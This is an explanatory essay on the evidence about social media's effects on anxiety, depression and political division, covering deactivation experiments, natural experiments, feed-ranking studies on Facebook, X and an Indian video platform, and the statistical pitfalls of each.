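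*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The new test must assign people at random, the early measurements must meet Prentice's condition after adjustment for users' characteristics, and the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the past data as in the new test. Random assignment is easy for a platform, but the other two assumptions are doubtful. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it next year, so a design that increases use this week won't necessarily make people stay longer. A team that knows the index can also exploit it. One workshop participant gave the example of sending a notification every seven days because activity on day seven had predicted activity on day sixty.

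For business outcomes, companies can check the predictions by waiting. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months and found the two indistinguishable after the first month. But Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

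No one appears to have published a validation of an early signal from platform data as a predictor of anxiety, depression or political division across experiments. The validations that Sigerson and colleagues collected used long-term commercial outcomes, such as daily users, retention and revenue. They also found that the best early predictor of a commercial outcome is often the same quantity measured early. For anxiety, that would be an early questionnaire, which has the same problems of cost and non-response as any other survey.

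Validating an index would also require long experiments that measure the harm itself. To learn the index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many experiments as the index has components. With five components and effects of 0.02 SD, it would need at least five long experiments and about 390,000 answers in total, collected about a year after each experiment began.

The existing long experiments would not be a fair sample either. Teams usually stop tests early when the results are clearly bad, so companies have much less long-term data on harmful changes than on beneficial ones. To learn which early signals precede harm, someone would have to leave people on a harmful design long enough to measure its effects on them. Facebook users whose feeds lacked the clickbait penalties may have been on such a design for two years, but the results that Sigerson and colleagues cite cover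 only how active those users were.

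## How much anxiety and depression does social media cause?

Server logs don't record anxiety, so researchers have to ask people about it. One of the most widely used questionnaires is the GAD-7, which the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and colleagues introduced in 2006 to screen for generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent, excessive worry. People report how often they have been bothered over the past two weeks by each of seven problems, including being unable to stop worrying and having trouble relaxing. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so totals run from 0 to 21.

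Scores of 5, 10 and 15 on the questionnaire mark the start of mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Clinicians usually treat a score of 10 as a reason for further assessment, not as a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues checked the questionnaire against clinical interviews, a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 89% of the people with the disorder and 82% of those without it. If 50 in every 1,000 teenagers have the disorder, that cut-off would flag about 45 of them and 171 of the other 950. A survey would therefore put about 22% of teenagers at or above the cut-off, more than four times the true rate of 5%.

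Cut-offs also make small shifts look large. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above the cut-off, worsening everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations raises that share to nearly 12%. A newspaper could then accurately report that cases had risen by almost a fifth.

Every such score depends on what people remember and are willing to report. Someone who feels low today may remember the past two weeks as worse than they were. Willingness to report can also change over time. Suppose 10% of teenagers have moderate anxiety in both 2010 and 2020, but the share of those anxious teenagers who admit it on a form rises from half to three-quarters. The measured rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, although the true rate hasn't changed.

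Groups may also use the same words differently. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked American users how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. After adjustment for other demographic differences, Republicans scored 0.48 SD better than Democrats, and women scored 0.22 SD worse than men. The answers alone can't show how much of either gap is a difference in feeling rather than in what people mean by "often".

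Random assignment removes much of this problem because both groups then contain a similar mix of frank and guarded people. It doesn't help if the treatment changes how people answer, which is a worry when participants know they have quit Facebook.

| Design | What researchers compare | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at one time | Heavy users and light users | Unhappy people may use social media more, or a third factor may cause both |
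| Repeated survey | The same people at different times | Another change in their lives may affect both use and mood |
| Natural experiment | Places that got a technology earlier or later | The places might have diverged anyway |
| Deactivation experiment | People who leave for payment and people who stay | Short duration, friends who stay, participants' expectations |
| Age limit | Age groups or countries, before and after a law | Evasion, and other changes at the same time |

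### Thousands of ways to analyse one survey

Anyone who analyses a large survey of teenagers has to decide which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, warn that this freedom can produce misleading findings when only significant results get published. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski addressed this problem with a specification curve analysis. They listed the defensible options for each decision, ran the analysis with the combinations of those options and reported all the results.

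In three sets of surveys covering about 350,000 adolescents, digital technology use had a small negative association with well-being. It explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Running many versions of the analysis guards against a researcher picking a favourite result. It can't tell cause from correlation, because a factor missing from the surveys is missing from every version.

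The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch think the small number comes from combining different things. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), they point out that "well-being" in this analysis included whether a child "shares readily with other children". A 2022 reanalysis of the same data, led by the psychologist Jean Twenge, kept only social media use and symptoms of anxiety and depression, and found a typical standardised association of about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall well-being, but 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression.

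The narrower outcome is the right one for a question about anxiety and depression, but both sides can describe the same data in ways that sound incompatible. Haidt and Rausch cite a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in which about a quarter of the girls spent at least five hours a day on social media. Before any adjustment for other differences, these girls were 2.65 times as likely to meet the criteria for depression as girls who spent less than an hour a day.

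In a hypothetical group of 1,000 girls, 250 are heavy users of social media. About 80 of them are depressed, as are 90 (12%) of the other 750. The correlation between heavy use and depression is then about 0.23, so heavy use "explains" only 5% of the variation in depression. But if the heavy users had the same 12% rate as the others, 30 of them would be depressed instead of 80. If the whole difference were causal, heavy use would account for 50 of the 170 cases, or 29%.

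A straight-line correlation can also miss a curved relationship. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made this objection to another paper by Orben and Przybylski. In that paper's main dataset, heavy users were twice as likely as light users to be depressed. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* describes a common pattern in which non-users are slightly worse off than people who use technology for about an hour a day, and well-being falls as use rises beyond that. A straight line through that pattern understates the difference between light and heavy users.

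Following the same people over time should help show whether social media use or unhappiness came first. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) separated differences between adolescents from changes within each one. It found effects that were "small at best", ran in both directions and depended on the method of analysis. But it measured life satisfaction, not depression. Haidt and Rausch rely on later studies of depressive symptoms, including one of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later increases in symptoms. They also acknowledge a 2025 study that found no such link.

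Experiments give reason to distrust non-experimental evidence, whichever way it points. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard non-experimental methods to their 2020 data, including comparisons of the same people over time. The results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), which reports an earlier experiment on Facebook, found that the correlation implied an effect of about 0.23 SD, while random assignment gave 0.09 SD. If the same proportion of the difference were causal among the 1,000 girls, heavy use would account for about 20 of the 170 cases, or 12%. Adults on Facebook may be a poor guide to fourteen-year-olds, so this figure only illustrates how much the estimate depends on the causal share.

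### When Facebook reached one campus after another

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates of its arrival with a long-running survey of college students' health. Their method, difference-in-differences, works like the IEEE 7010 comparison of users with non-users and makes the same assumption about equal change. Suppose average distress at a college that gets Facebook rises from 10 points to 12, while at a college still waiting for it the average rises from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is

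$$(12 - 10) - (11 - 10) = 1 \text{ point}$$

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both colleges, such as a recession or a growing willingness to admit distress.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and that more students reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder, and gives unfavourable comparisons with other students as the likely cause. If 10 in 100 students had depression before, a 9% increase would raise that to about 11.

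Because Facebook reached whole campuses, the estimate includes some of the spillovers that an experiment on scattered individuals misses. If students arranged more of their social life on the site, those who never joined could suffer too. But *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) notes that the site then had neither a feed of content nor general photo sharing. The result is therefore evidence about an online network of classmates, and it can't show what ranking by predicted engagement has added.

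Other natural experiments use the spread of broadband. Haidt and Rausch discuss studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after broadband arrived, especially among young women and girls. These studies can follow whole regions and sometimes use hospital records rather than questionnaires. But broadband brought streaming, games and online shopping as well as social media. An American study covering 2000 to 2008 found that broadband improved well-being and reduced suicides, which the study attributes mainly to stronger local economies. So broadband can affect mental health in ways that don't involve social media, and the other studies may have picked up some of those effects.

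### Paying people to stay away

A deactivation experiment pays randomly chosen people to stop using a platform and compares them with people who continue. For a 2019 paper, Allcott and colleagues recruited Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked each person how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks, and randomised those who named less than \$102. More than 90% of the people they paid stayed off, which freed an average of an hour a day. These participants spent more time on offline activities, including seeing friends and family and watching television alone.

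The 2025 paper covers two much larger experiments, run by academics and Meta researchers before the 2020 presidential election. They enrolled 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn \$150 by staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest could earn \$25 by staying off for just the first week. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

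The table gives improvements in SD for people who left. The two papers used somewhat different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final analysis | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks, compared with 1 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Overall index | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
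| Happiness | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Every estimate showed an improvement from leaving, but the larger experiments found smaller effects. Chance could easily explain the 2020 results for anxiety on either platform and for depression on Instagram. The overall Instagram result also missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. On a questionnaire with an SD of 5 points, an improvement of 0.06 SD is 0.3 points, equivalent to three in ten people improving one answer by one step. In a meta-analysis of 419 trials, psychological treatments improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had about 15%.

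These figures compare using one app with using whatever replaced it. In 2020, people who left Instagram spent about 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone time stayed roughly the same. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone time fell by only nine minutes. If TikTok and YouTube affect people in much the same way as Instagram, replacing Instagram with them should have little effect, even if the three apps together do a lot of harm.

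The averages also combine people who responded differently. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD after leaving Instagram, and no other group by age and sex improved half as much. The gains from leaving Facebook were larger for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, so the result for young women needs to be replicated, although it matches a concern many people had raised before the study. In the 2018 interviews, some participants were glad to have left and others felt cut off. One self-described introvert had relied on Facebook for much of their social life.

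Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. Haidt and Rausch favour Burnell and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 32 trials in which people cut back on social media or gave it up. With problematic studies removed, depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. With all the studies, the figures were 0.22 and 0.17, so the anxiety result depends heavily on which trials are included.

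Those 32 trials had 5,544 participants, or about 173 each, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 SD or larger. When the true effect is smaller, the trials that reach statistical significance are mostly ones that overestimated it by chance. If journals prefer statistically significant results, the published average will be too high. But many of the small trials restricted social media in general, which could have a larger effect than leaving a single platform.

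Another 2025 meta-analysis, by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, averaged 27 studies and found an improvement of 0.088 SD, which could be due to chance. Critics who reanalysed his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, while longer ones improved mental health by 0.156 SD. Haidt and Rausch interpret the early dip as withdrawal. It could equally come from the inconvenience of suddenly losing touch with people, and the short trials alone can't show which explanation is right.

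### What participants expect, and Project Mercury

Participants who quit Facebook for an experiment know that they have quit. Those who have read that social media makes people miserable may expect to feel better, and may report that they do. Suppose quitting has no effect, but half of the participants who quit report feeling 0.1 SD better because they expect to. The measured improvement would average 0.05 SD, about the size of the effects in the 2020 experiments.

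Researchers have ways to reduce this bias. The 2018 advertisements for participants mentioned neither Facebook deactivation nor well-being. In 2020, the control group also deactivated for a week, so everyone took part in a study about leaving a platform, and the three questions about mood came in a long survey about politics. Allcott and colleagues still say they can't rule out some bias. The 2018 results also leave room for doubt, because survey questions about the previous four weeks showed clear improvements, while brief text messages asking people how they felt during the experiment showed smaller ones, between 0.01 and 0.06 SD, that chance could explain. The text message responses may have been noisier, or people's beliefs about quitting may have affected how they remembered the month.

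Expectations are central to a dispute about Project Mercury, a study that Meta ran in 2020 with the measurement company Nielsen. Documents from a lawsuit by American school districts became public in November 2025. According to Haidt and Rausch, the documents describe an experiment in which a random group of users deactivated Facebook for a week. *The Case Against Social Media*, a shorter version of their argument published on After Babel, says the users deactivated Facebook or Instagram. In Meta's own summary, people who took the break reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

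The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee warned that if Meta kept the results quiet, it would be acting like tobacco companies. When Reuters reported the filings, Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

The objection is reasonable for a one-week study of people who knew what they had given up. It would be stronger if Meta had responded with a better design, such as asking one group to give up an app with a milder reputation. The 2020 election experiments, in which Meta staff took part, left less room for expectations to affect the results and still found small improvements. Mercury therefore found an effect in the same direction as the better evidence, but the quoted summary gives no effect size, so it adds little to estimates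 of how much anxiety and depression social media causes. The employees' remarks are evidence of what people at Meta believed, which matters more in court than in an estimate of harm.

### The dispute over whole populations

The 2026 edition of the *World Happiness Report*, an annual comparison of well-being across countries, focused on social media. Haidt and Rausch wrote their chapter as a case for the prosecution. They argue that ordinary use is not reasonably safe for adolescents. They also think the spread of social media in the early 2010s likely contributed substantially to the later rise in depression and anxiety in many Western countries, but accept that this is harder to prove.

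Haidt and Rausch present seven lines of evidence. Four are the kinds of study described above, and the others are the views of young people, of adults who work or live with them, and of company insiders. In a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said that social media hurt their mental health. Haidt and Rausch compare such reports to people's knowledge of their own food allergies, because some effects appear within minutes and recur often enough to notice. The argument is fair for mood after half an hour of scrolling, but it works less well for a slow change over several years, because teenagers can't know how those years would have gone without the apps.

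The chapter calls the seven lines of evidence independent. If each line alone doubled the odds that social media is harmful, seven independent lines would multiply the odds by $2^7$, or 128. But teenagers, parents and teachers have all heard the same news coverage, and one-off and repeated surveys can miss the same hidden causes. If the seven lines contained only as much information as four independent ones, the odds would rise by a factor of 16.

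To estimate the effect on a population, Haidt and Rausch apply the 0.22 SD improvement in well-being reported by Burnell and colleagues to a scale with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7% of people start below that line. Moving everyone up by 0.22 SD leaves 5.0% below it, which is the one-third fall in depression that Haidt and Rausch report. The table shows the same calculation with the results of the 2020 experiments.

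| Improvement applied to everyone | Share below the cut-off | Fall in cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | None |
| 0.041 SD (Instagram, all adults) | 7.1% | 7% |
| 0.060 SD (Facebook, all adults) | 6.8% | 11% |
| 0.111 SD (Instagram, women aged 18 to 24) | 6.2% | 19% |
| 0.22 SD (Burnell and colleagues) | 5.0% | 35% |

Even the smaller percentages would be a large number of people in a country the size of the United States. But the calculation assumes that everyone improves equally, that an effect measured over a few weeks would last, and that different questionnaires are interchangeable.

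The critics' best-known arguments predate the chapter. In a 2024 essay in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that when studies find a link over time, the link suggests that young people who already have problems use social media more, or differently. She also warned that blaming the platforms could distract from other causes of distress. Haidt and Rausch reply that none of the three studies she cited shows an effect only in that direction. Orben and Przybylski's results suggest that the associations are too small and depend too much on method to support a claim about a whole generation. A 2024 report by the US National Academies likewise did not conclude that social media had changed adolescent health at the population level.

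Part of the disagreement is about whom to study. The small correlations are averages over all adolescents, while Haidt and Rausch are most concerned about girls who spend five or more hours a day on these apps. If heavy use is the problem, heavy users should gain most from leaving. Neither of the Allcott papers found clear evidence of that when it split participants at the median level of use. But the participants were adults, and most of those above the median probably spent well under five hours a day on one platform. Orben's own later work suggests the link between use and subsequent well-being is strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, ages that no large deactivation experiment has covered.

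Researchers also disagree about how far experiments on people who leave social media alone understate the benefit of everyone leaving. Haidt and Rausch argue that these group effects could be much larger than the individual ones. The college study supports taking group effects seriously, but its estimate of 0.085 SD for whole campuses is only moderately larger than another study's 0.060 SD for individuals on a later version of Facebook. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD. Social media could account for most of that only if its effects were several times larger than either study found. Years of exposure during puberty might have effects that large, but no experiment has shown this.

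The two sides also disagree about how much proof to require. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. They argue that a mistaken restriction costs little, because children would only have to wait until 16, while mistaken inaction could harm millions. If $C_r$ is the cost of restricting a safe product and $C_h$ the cost of leaving a harmful one alone, restriction is the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds

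$$\frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

If failing to act does nine times as much harm as acting needlessly, a 10% chance that social media is harmful is enough to justify acting. Haidt and Rausch therefore ask for more proof than their own premises require. A critic can reject those premises, since 74% of the teenagers in the Pew survey said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Still, someone could use this reasoning to support an age limit while believing that the effect on anxiety is probably small.

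Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect in December 2025, could provide better evidence on group effects because many friends lose their accounts at once. Researchers could compare Australians just under and just over 16, but a sixteen-year-old whose younger friends have left the apps is affected too. They could instead compare Australian teenagers with those in New Zealand, though the two countries may differ in other ways that year.

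Evasion will also shrink any measured effect. Suppose that anxiety improves by 0.2 SD when under-16s leave social media together, but only 40% of them stop using it. The average improvement is then 0.08 SD, and detecting it takes about 2,450 answers in each group, or more after allowing for the similarity of pupils in the same school. If an evaluation found no change, researchers would need logs of actual use to tell whether children had stayed on the apps or had left without benefiting. The law is less than a year old, so no evaluation can yet show what happens to children who go through all of early adolescence without an account.

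## How much social division do ranking algorithms cause?

Social division is a relationship between people, so no questionnaire can measure it from one person's answers the way an anxiety questionnaire can roughly measure a teenager's anxiety. Suppose a conservative voter's support for tighter immigration rules rises from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The average gap between left and right stays the same if everyone else in the country also moves up by 10 points, but it widens by 20 points if conservatives move up by 10 and progressives move down by 10. The voter's answers, and everything a platform has logged about her, could be identical in both cases.

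Researchers also use the word "division" for at least four different things.

| Kind of division | What it means | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on issues | Political camps hold views that are far apart | Gap between the camps' average answers to policy questions |
| Affective polarization | People dislike political opponents as people | Ratings of each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) |
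| Separation | People mostly follow or read those who agree with them | Share of a person's contacts or feed that comes from their own side |
| Political violence | People attack or threaten others over politics or group identity | Police records, counts of hate crimes or deaths |

A platform can reduce one kind of social division without reducing the others. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. In the United States, leaving reduced disagreement on issues but had no measurable effect on affective polarization. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left came to view members of other groups less favourably. Reducing separation can also increase polarization. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which American Twitter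 users became more polarized after seeing posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party. Violence can increase even when other kinds of division decrease, since a platform could make ten million users slightly friendlier towards their opponents while helping fifty others plan an attack.

Past studies had measured affective polarization, one kind of social division, in so many ways that *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) uses the broader term "partisan animosity". Some researchers report only how warmly people rate their opponents, while others subtract that rating from the one people give their own side. A Democrat who rates Democrats at 75 and Republicans at 20 has a gap of 55. If she becomes disillusioned with her party and lowers its rating to 65, the gap narrows to 45, although she dislikes Republicans as much as before.

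### Meta's 2020 election experiments

Alongside the 2020 deactivation studies, academics and Meta researchers ran experiments that changed what people saw while they kept using the platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random subset of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Neither disagreement on issues nor affective polarization changed significantly.

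Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested separation more directly. Among 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the amount of content from politically like-minded sources by about a third during the election. Participants saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably, including affective polarization and how extreme people's views were. A further experiment reduced reshared posts and also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

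These results are good evidence that a less partisan or unranked feed would not quickly calm people down. They are much weaker evidence about how people came to hold their views, because participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiments began. As Milli and colleagues point out, the chronological-feed experiment also couldn't measure spillovers from changes in what people post.

In a 2024 letter in *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's feed included those changes, so for part of the study the researchers were comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was stricter than usual. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that untrustworthy posts make up 10% of the ordinary ranked feed, 7% of the emergency version and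 8% of the chronological feed. An experiment run during the emergency would find that switching to the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy posts by 1 percentage point, even though the same switch would lower it by 2 points in an ordinary month.

The criticism applies most directly to the finding that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy material. It could also apply to the findings about attitudes, but nobody can test this because the 2020 election can't be repeated with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

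### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried to change only how many hostile political posts people saw on X, formerly Twitter. Working without the company's help, they had participants install a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared.

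A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier researchers had treated as threats to democracy, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw, or about ten posts a day for someone who saw the median number of posts. The figure for all X users is probably lower, because the researchers excluded people with very little politics in their feeds.

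The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Participants used X normally for three days, then spent seven days with the altered feed or, in the control groups, an unaltered one. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test of seeing fewer hostile posts and 529 in a test of seeing more. The table compares each treated group with its own control group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

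| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards opponents afterwards, in degrees | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling, out of 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

*Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025. The paper summarises the effect as two points in either direction on the 100-point thermometer.

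Both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But the two tests moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts matter, which makes a fluke less likely. Participants' expectations probably explain little of the result, since about three-quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11 degrees to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, but a shift measured the day after a one-week intervention may not last. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

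Time spent on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly in the experiment, so someone tracking only engagement would probably have missed the effect on hostility. The experiment can't show how much hostility X's own ranking causes, because the control groups kept that ranking. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A system that rewards engagement may therefore spread hostile posts by promoting political posts in general.

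### Switching X's own ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 participants. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

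People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and their views on policy and current events were 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't switch. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch detectably changed a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarization (−0.004 SD for switching to the ranked feed and 0.002 SD for switching away from it).

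Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry between switching the ranking on and switching it off by the accounts people start following while it is on. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, and someone who later turns the ranking off still follows those accounts. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who hadn't. Most of Meta's users were already on ranked feeds before the 2020 study, so that study could test only the effect of switching the ranking off.

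The explanation is plausible but not certain. The estimates for switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and who were older, better educated and more interested in news than the other participants. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. X could also have changed its ranking during the study without the researchers knowing.

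The sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, but the shift seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If so, the ranking increased disagreement on issues without making people dislike their opponents more.

### How the results fit together

Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about their opponents, while Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues did not. One reason may be that the interventions differed in strength. Removing 91% of hostile posts warmed feelings by 2.11 degrees. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts removed, a chronological feed that removed 20% of them would warm feelings by only about 0.46 degrees. Detecting that reliably would require roughly 26,000 people, about 36 times the 727 in the fewer-posts test. Even the experiment on like-minded sources was slightly smaller than that.

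A chronological feed may also have effects that cancel out. In the 2020 experiment, it showed Facebook users less uncivil language but more political content, which could have pushed feelings in opposite directions. Opinions about the investigations into Trump, which people were still forming in 2023, were also easier to change than a dislike of the other party that many had held for decades. Finally, Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, rankings and users, so there is no reason to expect the same result on both.

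### The small group that sees the most

All these experiments report averages. Budak and colleagues argue that averages and large totals both mislead people about false and extremist content. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure newspapers often repeated. But those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. In the same period, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites.

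A small group of users accounts for most exposure to dubious and extremist sources. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users received 80% of the exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in the second half of 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for nearly 80% of exposure to extremist channels. Many of those viewers had subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from such channels. Budak and colleagues conclude that what people seek out matters more than what algorithms recommend.

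When exposure is concentrated among a few users, an average can hide large effects on them. Suppose users see an average of 10 dubious links a month, and 1% of users receive 80% of the total. Each heavy user then sees 800 links, and each of the others sees about two. If a ranking change made the heavy users 10 degrees more hostile and left everyone else alone, 2.5 million people in a country with 250 million users would become much more hostile, but average hostility would rise by only 0.1 degrees. The test of removing hostile posts on X could reliably detect only changes of about 2.8 degrees or more.

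An experiment that finds no average effect can't rule out serious harm among the few people with the highest exposure, but it isn't evidence of such harm either. Budak and colleagues recommend that platforms and researchers report exposure for these people as well as for the typical user, partly because some studies have linked social media to hate crimes and civil unrest.

Voluntary studies may miss people who often watch extremist channels, since they may not want researchers to monitor them. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, largely avoided this problem by working with a TikTok-like platform in India whose terms of service covered the experiment. For one million users, the platform replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts, while four million others kept the usual ranking. The study focused on political posts that verbally attacked India's Muslim minority and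 that Google's software classified as toxic.

In the first month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, partly because they spent 35% less time on the platform. Most of this drop in toxic views came from the people who had seen the most before. But they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Among about 8,000 survey participants, political attitudes were indistinguishable between the two groups. The results support Budak and colleagues' emphasis on demand, although a random feed is a drastic change that few platforms would make.

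Kalra also cites research by Müller and Schwarz, who found that anti-immigrant hate crimes fell when outside events reduced social media use. This is evidence about social media as a whole, not ranking. It does show why a survey of average attitudes can't replace a count of attacks, which very few people commit.

The argument about concentration covers false and extremist material, not ordinary hostility between supporters of mainstream parties. About one post in ten in Piccardi and colleagues' sample was hostile, so the posts that changed people's feelings were not rare among politically active users. Most of the evidence on exposure also comes from the United States and Western Europe. Facebook spent 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and handling false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to content from outside the United States. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to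 be higher in countries that get less attention.

### What simulations can and cannot establish

Nobody can restart a society with a different ranking rule, but researchers can simulate one. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled readers who choose from a ranked list of ten news articles. Each click changes the article's popularity, which determines its place in the list for later readers. For readers in the same political group (left, centre or right), the gain in popularity is

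$$\Delta p = 1 + \eta h$$

where $h$ is 1 if the reader also likes or shares the article and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the extra reward for that engagement. For readers in the other groups, the gain is multiplied by $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0$ everyone sees the same list, and when $\lambda = 1$ each group's list depends only on its own members.

D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured the behaviour of 432 people. Those with extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for moderates and centrists. With $\eta = 100$, a click from a reader with extreme views therefore adds about 51 points to an article's popularity on average, while a click from a moderate who reacts to 35% of articles adds 36. Higher-ranked articles also get more clicks, so an early advantage tends to grow.

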